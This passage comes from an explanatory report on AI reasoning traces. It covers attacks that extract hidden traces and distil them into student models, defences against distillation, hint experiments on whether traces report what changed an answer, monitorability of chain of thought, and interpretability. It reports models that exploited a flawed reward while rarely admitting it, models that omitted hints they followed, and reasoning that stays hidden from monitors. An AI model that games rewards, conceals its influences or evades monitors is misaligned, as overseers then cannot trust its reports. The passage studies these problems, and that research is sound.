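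The 54.0% figure is surprising because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after the August repairs had stopped Panfilov and colleagues' attack. More than half of the adaptive attacks on earlier reasoning still succeeded. Some of them may have used the compaction flaw, which remained open until late October. Either way, the failure of one published attack after the repairs was poor evidence that the reasoning was safe.

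An adaptive test is therefore much more informative than replaying a list of known attacks. When Qu and colleagues restarted their search against models with a new defence, the average success rate doubled from the lower level seen with the defence in place. OpenAI also holds the original traces, so it can check whether an extracted text is a real copy. If it made that comparison, the 0.2% figure is better evidence of how often extraction succeeds than anything in the EchoCoT experiments on closed models.

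But OpenAI chose the attackers, and the result depends on how good they were. Its six models might all have missed a weakness that a person would find by studying an obscure feature of the service, as Xint did with compaction. A low success rate would then show only that the defences held against the methods they tried. The result would be more convincing with independent testers who used their own methods and were paid for success.

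The average could also hide a strong attacker. If all six models made the same number of attempts, and five never succeeded while the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time, the average would be 0.2%. A real attacker who discovered the sixth model's method would use it every time.

A large number of attempts can also make up for a low success rate, as in the example of the 100,000 prompts. If each of July's 16,000 requests had been a separate attack, a 54.0% success rate would have yielded 8,640 traces, and a 0.2% rate would have yielded 32. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI has been acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, so the number of attempts could be much larger than in July. But an attack in OpenAI's test may have taken many requests, in which case 16,000 requests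 would yield fewer traces.

The figures also apply to GPT-6.2 Astra with its updated safeguards, not to every OpenAI model available to customers. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI is extending some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. The older model's reasoning may be good enough for an attacker who wants training data, and OpenAI has not published a success rate for GPT-6 Astra with those improvements.

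## What reasoning traces add when another model is trained on them

Any paying customer can collect a model's answers and, usually, summaries of its reasoning. Hidden traces are worth extracting as training data only if a student model learns something from them that it would not learn from the visible text. Researchers have tested this by training the same student on different kinds of text. The results depend heavily on what happens to the student afterwards.

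### The loss with and without a trace

Supervised fine-tuning lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the student gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next in an example text. Call the question *x*, the answer *y*, and the student's probability for a token *p*. When the examples contain only answers, the loss for one example is:

*L* = −Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier answer tokens)

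When a trace *r* comes before the answer, the student has to predict both:

*L* = −Σⱼ log *p*(*r*ⱼ | *x*, earlier trace tokens) − Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *r*, earlier answer tokens)

A 50-token answer gives the student model 50 predictions to learn from. Adding an 800-token trace raises that to 850, or 17 times as many. The trace also makes the answer easier to predict, because the steps leading to it are already in the text.

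But 17 times as many tokens don't give the student 17 times as much to learn, because it can already predict most of them. A token that it expects with 99% probability adds only 0.01 to the loss, while one that it expects with 5% probability adds about 3. If 780 of the trace's 800 tokens were of the first kind and 20 were of the second, those 20 would account for nearly 90% of the trace's loss. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) similarly points out that the tokens the student finds least likely cause the largest updates to it. But a token can be unlikely for reasons unrelated to the math, such as odd phrasing, and learning to predict it won't make the student better at math.

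Training on extra text can even make a model worse. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on GPT-5.4 mini's answers, and Qwen's score on the MATH500 problems fell slightly, from 71.2% to 68.4%. When they added GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning summaries, typically about 600 tokens each, the score fell to 19.8%. One summary that they print describes a plan to compute two vectors and solve some equations, but contains none of the arithmetic. A model trained on such summaries might learn to describe steps without carrying them out. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because summaries of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did far less damage. The format of GPT-5.4 mini's texts may also have been a poor match for the tests.

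A small number of good traces can be useful. In an early experiment, *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Public training sets have since grown much larger. OpenThoughts has 114,000 examples, and a later version has 1.2 million.

### Training on reconstructed traces

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues published Trace Inversion, a method for reconstructing hidden reasoning traces. They collect traces from a model that shows its reasoning, have another model summarise them, and train an inversion model to recover each trace from the question, summary and answer. The inversion model then reconstructs the hidden-reasoning model's traces, and the student is trained on each reconstruction followed by the hidden-reasoning model's real answer.

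The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores after different kinds of training. JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and math questions from the JEE exam. The inversion model was trained on R1's traces.

| What the student learned from | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 1.6% |
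| Reconstructed traces and GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% |

The paper compares the student's score of 76.0% after training on reasoning traces with its 68.4% after training on answers alone. Training on answers alone had made the student worse, however, and the gain over the untrained student is 4.8 points. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 52.4% with traces and 13.0% with answers alone, but it had scored 42.1% before any training, so its gain over the untrained model is 10.3 points.

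The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the claim that the method steals GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. R1 is free to download and about as good at these tests as GPT-5.4 mini. Training on R1's real traces worked equally well on JEEBench, and for the Llama student it worked better on both tests. A company that already had R1 would have gained little from GPT-5.4 mini, and some of the skill in the reconstructed traces probably came from R1.

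Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried an inversion model trained on a much weaker model's traces. The student then scored 73.2% on MATH500 and 31.6% on JEEBench, compared with 63.2% and 19.7% when it was trained directly on the weak model's traces. This is better evidence that something useful came from GPT-5.4 mini, although the student scored only 2.0 and 3.3 points higher than it did without training.

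The student scored higher on MATH500 when it was trained on more data. With 5,000 questions put to GPT-5.4 mini, it scored 67.0%, below its starting score, but with 15,000 it scored 80.8%. Collecting answers and summaries for 10,000 questions cost $173.28.

### What hiding the original protects

Zhang and colleagues also used R1 as the target, which let them compare the effect of training on real traces with that of training on reconstructed ones. On JEEBench, R1's real traces raised the Qwen student's score by 15.4 points. An inversion model that had learned from the weak model reconstructed traces from summaries and answers, and these raised the score by 8.0 points. When the inversion model had only the answers, the gain was 1.4 points.

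In that test, hiding the trace but showing a summary protected about half of the trace's training value, and hiding both protected nearly all of it. Someone copying a model depends less on the summary if they start with a better model. When the inversion model had learned from R1 and the target was GPT-5.4 mini, working without summaries lowered the student's scores by only about 2 points on JEEBench and 4 on MATH500.

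Real traces aren't always the best training material. When an inversion model trained on R1 reconstructed R1's own traces, a student trained on the reconstructions scored 74.1% on MATH500, even without summaries, compared with 72.2% for the same student trained on the real traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dead ends in R1's traces add noise. But on JEEBench, the student did better with the real traces (43.7% against 33.2%), so the dead ends may be more useful on harder problems, though two tests are not enough to establish this.

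### After reinforcement learning

All of these scores come from students tested straight after fine-tuning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026) argues that a serious developer would go on to train the student by reinforcement learning, and that this changes which texts are worth stealing.

One study trained models on the same math questions by distillation, by reinforcement learning, and by distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case. The combination beat both, but limited resources meant it was tested only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

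Their explanation uses a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the attempts are independent:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a correct solution if the model sometimes produces one. Suppose a student model makes 8 attempts at each problem during training. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the student has an 8% chance of finding a correct solution. If distillation raises the success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 57%. The student would still score badly on an ordinary test, but it would find correct solutions to reinforce much more often. Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern. Distillation raised pass@*k* for large *k*, and reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on the first attempt.

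A rough trace may therefore be good enough. It only has to make correct solutions possible for the student, and later training can remove bad habits the student learned from it. To test this, the researchers gave summaries and answers to a small model and had it write fuller traces, without training it for the job as Zhang and colleagues had done. After reinforcement learning, students trained on these traces improved about as much as students trained on full traces. The researchers also used the method on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and concluded that the summaries those companies provide contain enough information to copy their models' reasoning ability.

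The students were small, and the problems were mostly school and competition math, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning helps less when answers are hard to check, or when even a distilled student almost never succeeds, so better traces might help more in those cases.

In a study it described in November 2026, OpenAI tested how much more cyber capability a student model gains from a teacher model's exact reasoning traces than from the text an ordinary user can see. That visible text includes final responses, reasoning summaries and the teacher's interactions with tools. Both versions of the student started from the same pretrained model and learned from the teacher's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity, which are harmless tasks but might teach skills that are also useful for attacks.

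After fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually did better. OKDiario reports that after further training, it stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the other student did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable describes the further training as reinforcement learning and the budget as one for inference, the computing power the student can use while working on a problem. It says, less precisely than OKDiario, that the advantage persisted at "higher" budgets.

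One possible reason is that a student trained on full traces learns to reason at length, so a tight budget cuts it off before it finishes, while a student trained on summaries learns to be brief. If so, the value of the exact traces depends on who uses the student. Someone planning a cyberattack on a valuable target could pay for the largest budget, which gives some support to OpenAI's conclusion that protecting traces may limit the spread of dangerous abilities. A company selling a cheap chatbot might be better off with the summaries that OpenAI already provides.

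OpenAI hides its models' reasoning traces, but its result supports that practice less than one might expect, which makes the result more believable. It also fits reasonably well with Javaheri and colleagues' work, since reinforcement learning removed much of the advantage of having the original traces in both studies. OpenAI still found an advantage at the top budget, perhaps because its tasks were harder or its student models were larger.

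### Defences that make the student worse

Some researchers have tried to make traces less useful for training other models instead of hiding them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes two methods. One uses an assistant model to rewrite a trace so that it keeps its meaning but a student model learns less from it. The other uses a mathematical search to find changes that harm the training of a stand-in student model. The reformulation paper from 2025 describes a method that changes the wording and structure of traces, using a small extra model to limit the overhead. It is meant to keep the information intact for human readers.

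If this worked, a developer could show customers the traces without giving rivals good training data, but the customers would be reading edited text. Someone debugging a program might not mind, but an auditor would have to ask whether the rewriting had removed an important hesitation or admission.

It is also doubtful how well such defences hold up. Javaheri and colleagues point out that earlier studies had tested students only after distillation. They tested antidistillation sampling, a well-known defence that alters the teacher's output during generation to "poison" a student. At the three strengths they tested, the alterations also reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value, so a teacher that had solved 80% of problems would solve 72%, 56% or 11%.

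Immediately after distillation, the poisoned students did worse than a student that had learned from normal traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap had almost vanished at the two lower strengths, and those students did better than one that had never learned from a teacher. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher was nearly useless. No company would sell such a model, and Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would probably be too much. They tested only one defence on one very small student, so the rewriting methods may be more durable.

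Another objection, from Zhang and colleagues, is that a copier can ignore a poisoned trace and reconstruct one from the answer. A developer could respond by leaving steps out of the answers too, but this would hurt honest customers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof and needs every step, just as someone collecting training data does. They think defences that work on batches of requests may be more promising than changes to individual replies.

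Traces can also carry a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a student model might pick up and reproduce. The trace-rewriting paper adapts its method to plant one. A watermark could help a developer prove copying afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. According to Zhang and colleagues, nobody yet knows whether a watermark would survive reconstruction followed by fine-tuning.

### The Kimi K3 comparison

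Without a watermark, an outsider who suspects distillation has to look for similarities between the models. Panfilov and colleagues did this using traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol that they had decoded from encrypted blocks. The models they examined included Kimi K3, the main subject of the American accusations against Moonshot. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied the charge in July and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

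The researchers gave six open-weight models 90 problems, 12 from the AIME and 78 from Codeforces. They started each model's reasoning with the first four words of Claude's trace for the same problem and let the model continue. If a model had learned from Claude's reasoning, these words might be enough to make it write in Claude's style.

To measure the similarity, they removed the four words and trained a classifier to distinguish the model's reasoning from Claude's using short sequences of characters. A score of 1 means the classifier separates the two sets of traces perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. With Claude's opening words, K3's score fell from 0.99 to 0.97, and the score for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 fell from 0.99 to 0.94. Scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, two older Kimi models and Inkling, another open-weight model, did not fall comparably.

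These effects are small, and the classifier could still nearly always tell K3 from Claude. A control experiment makes the K3 result look even weaker. Opening words from Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's own older models, lowered K3's score against Claude to 0.96. That shift is at least as large as the one Claude's words produced, so K3's style may simply be easy to disturb.

The shared phrases are not very distinctive, either. Without Claude's opening, K3's 40 most characteristic words and phrases included none of Claude's 40. With the opening, K3 shared 12 and GLM-5.2 shared 15. The shared phrases included variations on "hmm let me reconsider", and one verbal habit can account for several of them.

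K3's visible answers changed more. On 30 questions from a difficult exam for AI models, the researchers supplied the first 1% of Claude's trace (two to nine tokens in their printed examples). K3's answers shared more short phrases with Claude's on 29 of the 30 questions. On the science and math questions, the overlap rose from 0.16 to 0.31, while for Inkling it hardly changed. An opening from Inkling's reasoning did not make K3's answers significantly more like Inkling's, so the effect seems to have something to do with Claude. But the researchers generated up to 100 answers at a time and scored the one closest to Claude's, so the figures describe K3's most Claude-like answers, not its typical ones.

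K3 also resembled an OpenAI model without any prompting, sharing 12 of its 40 characteristic phrases with GPT-5.6 Sol. Several of the K3 traces the researchers print begin "We need need", a repetition that also appears in the GPT-5 trace they decoded. Training that favours short reasoning could conceivably produce similar clipped language in both companies' models, but the resemblance is still striking.

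The researchers found no evidence that K3 had memorised Claude's traces. They estimated that it would take about 10 billion attempts to get K3 to reproduce a particular 16-token stretch. They say their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation", and list as limitations the small number of problems, possible errors in the decoded traces, and differences in how outside companies ran the models.

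K3 could resemble Claude for other reasons. Claude's writing is all over the internet, including in the thousands of published agent sessions that the same researchers collected, and K3 could have picked up its style there or from another model that had. Even if Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's outputs, the comparison can't show whether it used hidden traces or ordinary answers, and the clearest likeness was in the answers. A more direct test would be to look for signs that particular texts were in K3's training data. The method Panfilov and colleagues mention requires a version of K3 from before the suspected training, which they did not have.

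## Hint experiments on whether traces report what changed the answer

A trace that misstates how a model reached its answer may still be good training data, but it can mislead an auditor. To find out how often this happens, researchers add a hint to a question, check whether the model's answer changes, and read the trace for any mention of the hint.

### One question, asked twice

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which planet has the shortest day: Earth (A), Mars (B), Jupiter (C) or Saturn (D). The model correctly picks C. Researchers ask again in a new session, but add that a Stanford astronomy professor believes the answer is D. This time the model picks D. In its trace, it gives true facts about Saturn, that it turns once in under 11 hours and much faster than Earth or Mars, but doesn't mention the professor's opinion, which seems to have changed the answer.

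Researchers exclude the question if the model stays with C or changes to A or B. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

Some of these switches would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers ask 1,000 questions with four options each. After the hint, the model keeps its answer on 700 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 240, and switches to one of the other two options on 60. The hint doesn't explain those 60 switches, which average 30 per option. If random switches are spread evenly across the options, about 30 of the 240 switches to the hinted answer were random too.

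Call the switches to the hinted answer *s*, the switches to other answers *o*, the number of options *n*, and the switches whose traces mention the hint *m*. Then:

corrected rate = *m* / (*s* − *o* / (*n* − 2))

If 84 of the traces mention the hint, the raw rate is 84 / 240, or 35%. The corrected rate is 84 / 210, or 40%.

The correction assumes that responses which switch at random never mention the hint, and that random switches don't favour the hinted answer. The second assumption is doubtful when the hint is correct, because a model that got a question wrong once may get it right the next time without help. The correction would then remove too few switches, and the model would look less faithful than it is. Asking the question several times without the hint would directly measure how often the answer changes at random.

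### The experiments of 2023

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer credited to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written explanations didn't mention the cues. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this work the foundational demonstration for modern language models.

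In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the trace rather than the question. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut its traces short, put mistakes in them, reworded them, or replaced them with dots, and checked whether the answers changed.

In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The trace clearly affected the answer, much as the altered carry did in Zhu and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

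Having the full trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time in the algebra set that this example came from, but less than 10% of the time in three sets of school-level science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without a trace, so it probably rarely needed one. Larger models also produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied.

Lanham and colleagues note that if the model had settled on its answer before writing the trace, there is less reason to trust the trace, but its account could still be accurate. A trace that does affect the answer can also leave out an important cause, and the hint experiments test for such omissions.

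### Anthropic's 2025 study

The best-known hint experiment is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). It tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

There were six types of hint. The two social ones were another person's opinion and a claim that the model had already given that answer. The other four were a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, a snippet of grading code that revealed the expected answer, and a statement that the answer had been obtained through unauthorised access.

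*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results as showing that when a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. Unfaithful traces also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length and detail are not signs that a trace is complete.

The researchers then tried reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome, which might lead a model to rely more on its trace and so report more of what influenced it. The mention rate rose modestly, then levelled off.

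In another test, the models could exploit a flaw in the reward by using hints. Training made them use hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, even though the reward depended on outcomes and did not punish them for admitting anything. This is the study's most worrying result for anyone who wants to catch cheating during training. OpenAI argued in 2024 that developers should avoid training the trace to look acceptable. That may be good advice, but avoiding such training was not enough to make these models reliably report the hints.

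### Have the rates changed?

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested.

The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, a much higher rate than in the 2025 study. This doesn't necessarily mean that models in general had become more faithful, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and its own rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests three possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the company serving R1 may have updated it, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

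Comparisons within the new study are safer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, scored 89.9%, compared with 74.8% for the older R1. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3%, compared with 56.3% for the older QwQ-32B. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, though. The lowest score was 39.7%, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash. Size alone didn't explain the differences, since two models with 32 billion parameters were almost 25 points apart.

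The rates also depend on how researchers decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young's main method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any trace containing certain phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The table shows the share of traces each method counted as faithful.

| Hint | Cases | Claude as judge | Phrases, then panel |
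|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search and Claude differ most on the professor hint. A trace can easily mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds, as if the opinion had made no difference. The phrase search counts this as faithful, while Claude may not. Which method is better depends on the purpose. The mention would help a monitor looking for possible influences, but the trace would still mislead someone who wants to know why the model changed its answer.

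*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, scored the same 10,276 cases with the phrase search alone and got 74.4%. The panel raised this to 82.6%. But the panel received at most 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 700 English words, while the median trace from one model was 3,818 tokens. The panel would have missed any mention outside that excerpt.

An overall acknowledgement rate also depends on which hints change a model's answers. The unauthorised hint accounts for nearly a third of Young's cases, and models acknowledged it more often than any other. If each of the five types in the table counted equally, Claude's overall rate would fall from 69.7% to about 63%.

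How often a model follows hints also matters. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* separates the chance that a model follows a hint from the chance that it then conceals the hint. Qwen3.5-27B followed 44.6% of Young's hints, the most of any model, and failed to acknowledge about 32% of the ones it followed. Seed-1.6-Flash followed only 22.4% but failed to acknowledge about 60% of those. Multiplying the two rates suggests that each model followed a hint without acknowledging it in roughly 13 or 14% of runs, even though their faithfulness scores are almost 30 points apart.

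Models may acknowledge hints that point to the right answer much less often than hints that point to a wrong one. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that follows a wrong hint often has to explain away a conflict with its own working, which might make it more likely to mention the hint. A correct hint creates no such conflict, and it is harder to tell whether the model needed it. Young's rates are therefore a poor guide to how often models acknowledge helpful hints.

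*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also looks at cases that most hint experiments leave out, where the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue. These made up 67 to 76% of its cases. Many models didn't mention the cue in these cases either, and the paper counts this as hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too harsh, since a cue that didn't affect the answer may not have belonged in the explanation. But an auditor who wants to know about every attempt to influence a model would still want the trace to mention the cue.

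### What the answer leaves out

Commercial customers usually see the answer without the trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured what these customers miss by searching the same 12 models' traces and answers separately for words connected with the hint. The search covered 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Cases | Share |
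|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In about 67% of these cases, the answer contained no sign of the hint. In about 12%, neither the answer nor the trace did. The difference was largest for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose traces contained hint-related words 93% of the time, while none of its 819 answers did.

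This is good evidence that a trace contains useful information missing from the answer. It is weaker evidence that models deliberately hide the hints. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so they had little reason to discuss a professor or an answer key in their reply. Young suspects that the difference comes from training, not intentional deception.

The search words were also fairly loose. They included "consistent" for the hint about an earlier answer and "evaluation" for the hint about grading, and either word could easily appear in a trace thousands of tokens long that never refers to the hint. The real share of cases with no acknowledgment anywhere could therefore be higher than 11.8%. It could also be lower, because the search would have missed traces that described the hint in other words.

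Reasoning models seem to acknowledge hints more than models without reasoning training. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Alibaba's QwQ 32B scored 81.7% on a hint from a Stanford professor, while the company's Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%. On a hint based on unethically obtained information, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So the low rates in Anthropic's study don't mean that reasoning training made traces worse.

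### Is an omission the same as a false account?

The hint test treats a trace as unfaithful if it leaves out one known influence. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a network performs far more calculations in parallel than a few paragraphs of text can report.

They first ran the usual test on three small models. As usual, it labelled most of the traces unfaithful, at least 80% for every combination of hint and question set. They then replaced each trace labelled unfaithful with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed for more than 20% of these traces in many set-ups, and for 60% in one.

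In the planet example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to compare Saturn with Earth and Mars but leave out Jupiter, and that comparison could then produce the answer D. The trace would be part of how the hint worked, even though it never mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that some of a hint's influence on the answer passed through traces that didn't mention it.

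This is a fair objection to calling such a trace merely a justification for an answer the model had already chosen. But it doesn't help an auditor much. Someone who read the planet trace could correctly conclude that the comparison mattered and still not know that a professor was involved.

In their other experiment, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated up to 128 traces per question and estimated the probability that at least one trace in a batch of *k* mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, this probability reached almost 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b at *k* = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They take the increase with *k* as a sign that many of the omissions are due to incompleteness.

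The 90% figure overstates how often a monitor would see the hint mentioned, because a monitor normally has only one trace for each action, the model having acted only once. By the same formula as pass@*k*, a 13% chance of a mention in each trace is enough to give a chance of about 90% across 16 independent traces. At that rate, a monitor with one trace would miss the hint 87% of the time. Even reading 16 traces made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares next to the suggested answer.

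Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting the hint doesn't prove a trace is unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful. A failed hint test is best read as evidence that the trace left out something important, but it doesn't show that the steps the model wrote were false or useless.

### Hints that take work to use

A model can follow a professor's suggestion without any reasoning, because it only has to copy a letter. Dangerous behaviour may require reasoning. To hide a flaw in a large program, for example, a model would have to plan where to put it and how to get it past the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore studied clues that a model could use only by reasoning about them.

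Suppose a clue tells the model to multiply 8493 by 7, divide by 4 and use the remainder to pick the answer, with 0 for A, 1 for B and so on. The product is 59451, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the answer is D. A model that can't do this without written steps has to put the multiplication in its trace, where a monitor can see it. (The clue is invented for illustration.)

METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests on questions that the models could not feasibly answer without a clue, which makes it much easier to tell when a model used one. In an ordinary hint experiment, a model might switch its answer from C to D at random, but a correct answer to one of these questions almost certainly comes from the clue.

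When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. This standard is looser than the one in Anthropic's study because the model doesn't have to say that the clue decided its answer, as long as the monitor can infer that it did. In the terms used earlier, METR measured monitorability and Anthropic measured faithfulness.

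The two results are compatible. Anthropic's central finding still holds, since Young's replication also found that models leave out simple hints that change their answers. A trace with no sign of an influence therefore doesn't show that there was none. The result on flawed rewards also holds, because using a hint that gives away the answer takes little or no reasoning. The exact percentages are much less certain, because R1's rate nearly doubled between the two studies.

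METR's result shows that Anthropic's figures for simple hints can't be assumed to hold for elaborate schemes. Even if a model mentions only 25% of simple hints, a monitor might catch more than 25% of elaborate schemes, because a scheme might need so much written planning that the model could hardly leave it out.

In 2026, Dhoot tested the same distinction on 11 models from six families, repeating earlier work by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini models. The models silently followed simple hints much more often than the baseline rate, but followed complex hints at close to that rate. This supports the idea that the problem is mostly with easy tasks. But if the models hardly used the complex hints, the experiment could reveal little about whether they can use one without showing it, so METR's result is better evidence on that point.

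Dhoot's post also quotes Claude Opus 4.8 on a biology question. The model first concludes that "the answer should be A", then writes, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." Presumably the hint pointed to D. A strict judge might mark the trace as unfaithful if it never gives the source of D, but a careful reader would notice that something had gone wrong.

METR's finding depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning, and newer models need to do so less often. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that their model did no better with dots in place of its trace than with no trace. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) repeated this kind of test on recent commercial and open-weight models and found that many benefit from meaningless filler.

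Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. Claude Opus 4.6 improved even more on the first task, from 61.7% to 91.7%, but its interface didn't allow the same set-up, which may have distorted the result. The models were doing useful work that didn't appear in the text they produced.

GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of the problems right on one of the tasks, multiplication, even without the filler. A clue based on 8493 × 7 might therefore force a small model to show its working but leave no sign in GPT-5.5's trace. Anyone relying on METR's result for a new model would first have to measure which tasks that model can do without writing anything down.

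## Comparing a written trace with the network's internal computation

Hint experiments can show that a professor's opinion changed a model's answer, but not how. In the planet example, the facts about Saturn could be padding for an answer the model had already chosen, or part of a real but biased comparison, and the trace and answer would look the same either way. Testing the model on more questions would narrow the possibilities, but two different processes can give the same outputs on every question a researcher tries.

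Interpretability researchers identify features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to concepts, and trace how one feature influences another. They then change a feature to see whether the output changes. This requires access to the network's internals, so someone who had extracted a perfect copy of a closed model's trace still couldn't check it this way.

### Tracing an answer through the network

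In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network. The substitute has 30 million features, many with a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues call it a replacement model in *Circuit Tracing*.

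The researchers used it to draw graphs of the features that contributed to an answer. When Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. To check this in Haiku itself, they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, alongside the two-step route through Texas.

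### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimated the total, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Haiku answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the graph for the answer contained the same features as before, with an estimate of the total in place of the carry in that explanation.

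The account is partly right, because the network did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while a different part of the learning process produced the circuits that do the adding.

A separate experiment supports the last-digit route. The same 6-and-9 feature is active when Haiku completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

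Haiku is not a reasoning model, and it explained its method only after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. If a reasoning model had written "carry the 1" before its answer, that step could have determined the result, as the altered carry did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The addition example is therefore good evidence against trusting a model's later account of its method, but much weaker evidence against trusting reasoning traces.

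### Working backwards from a suggested answer

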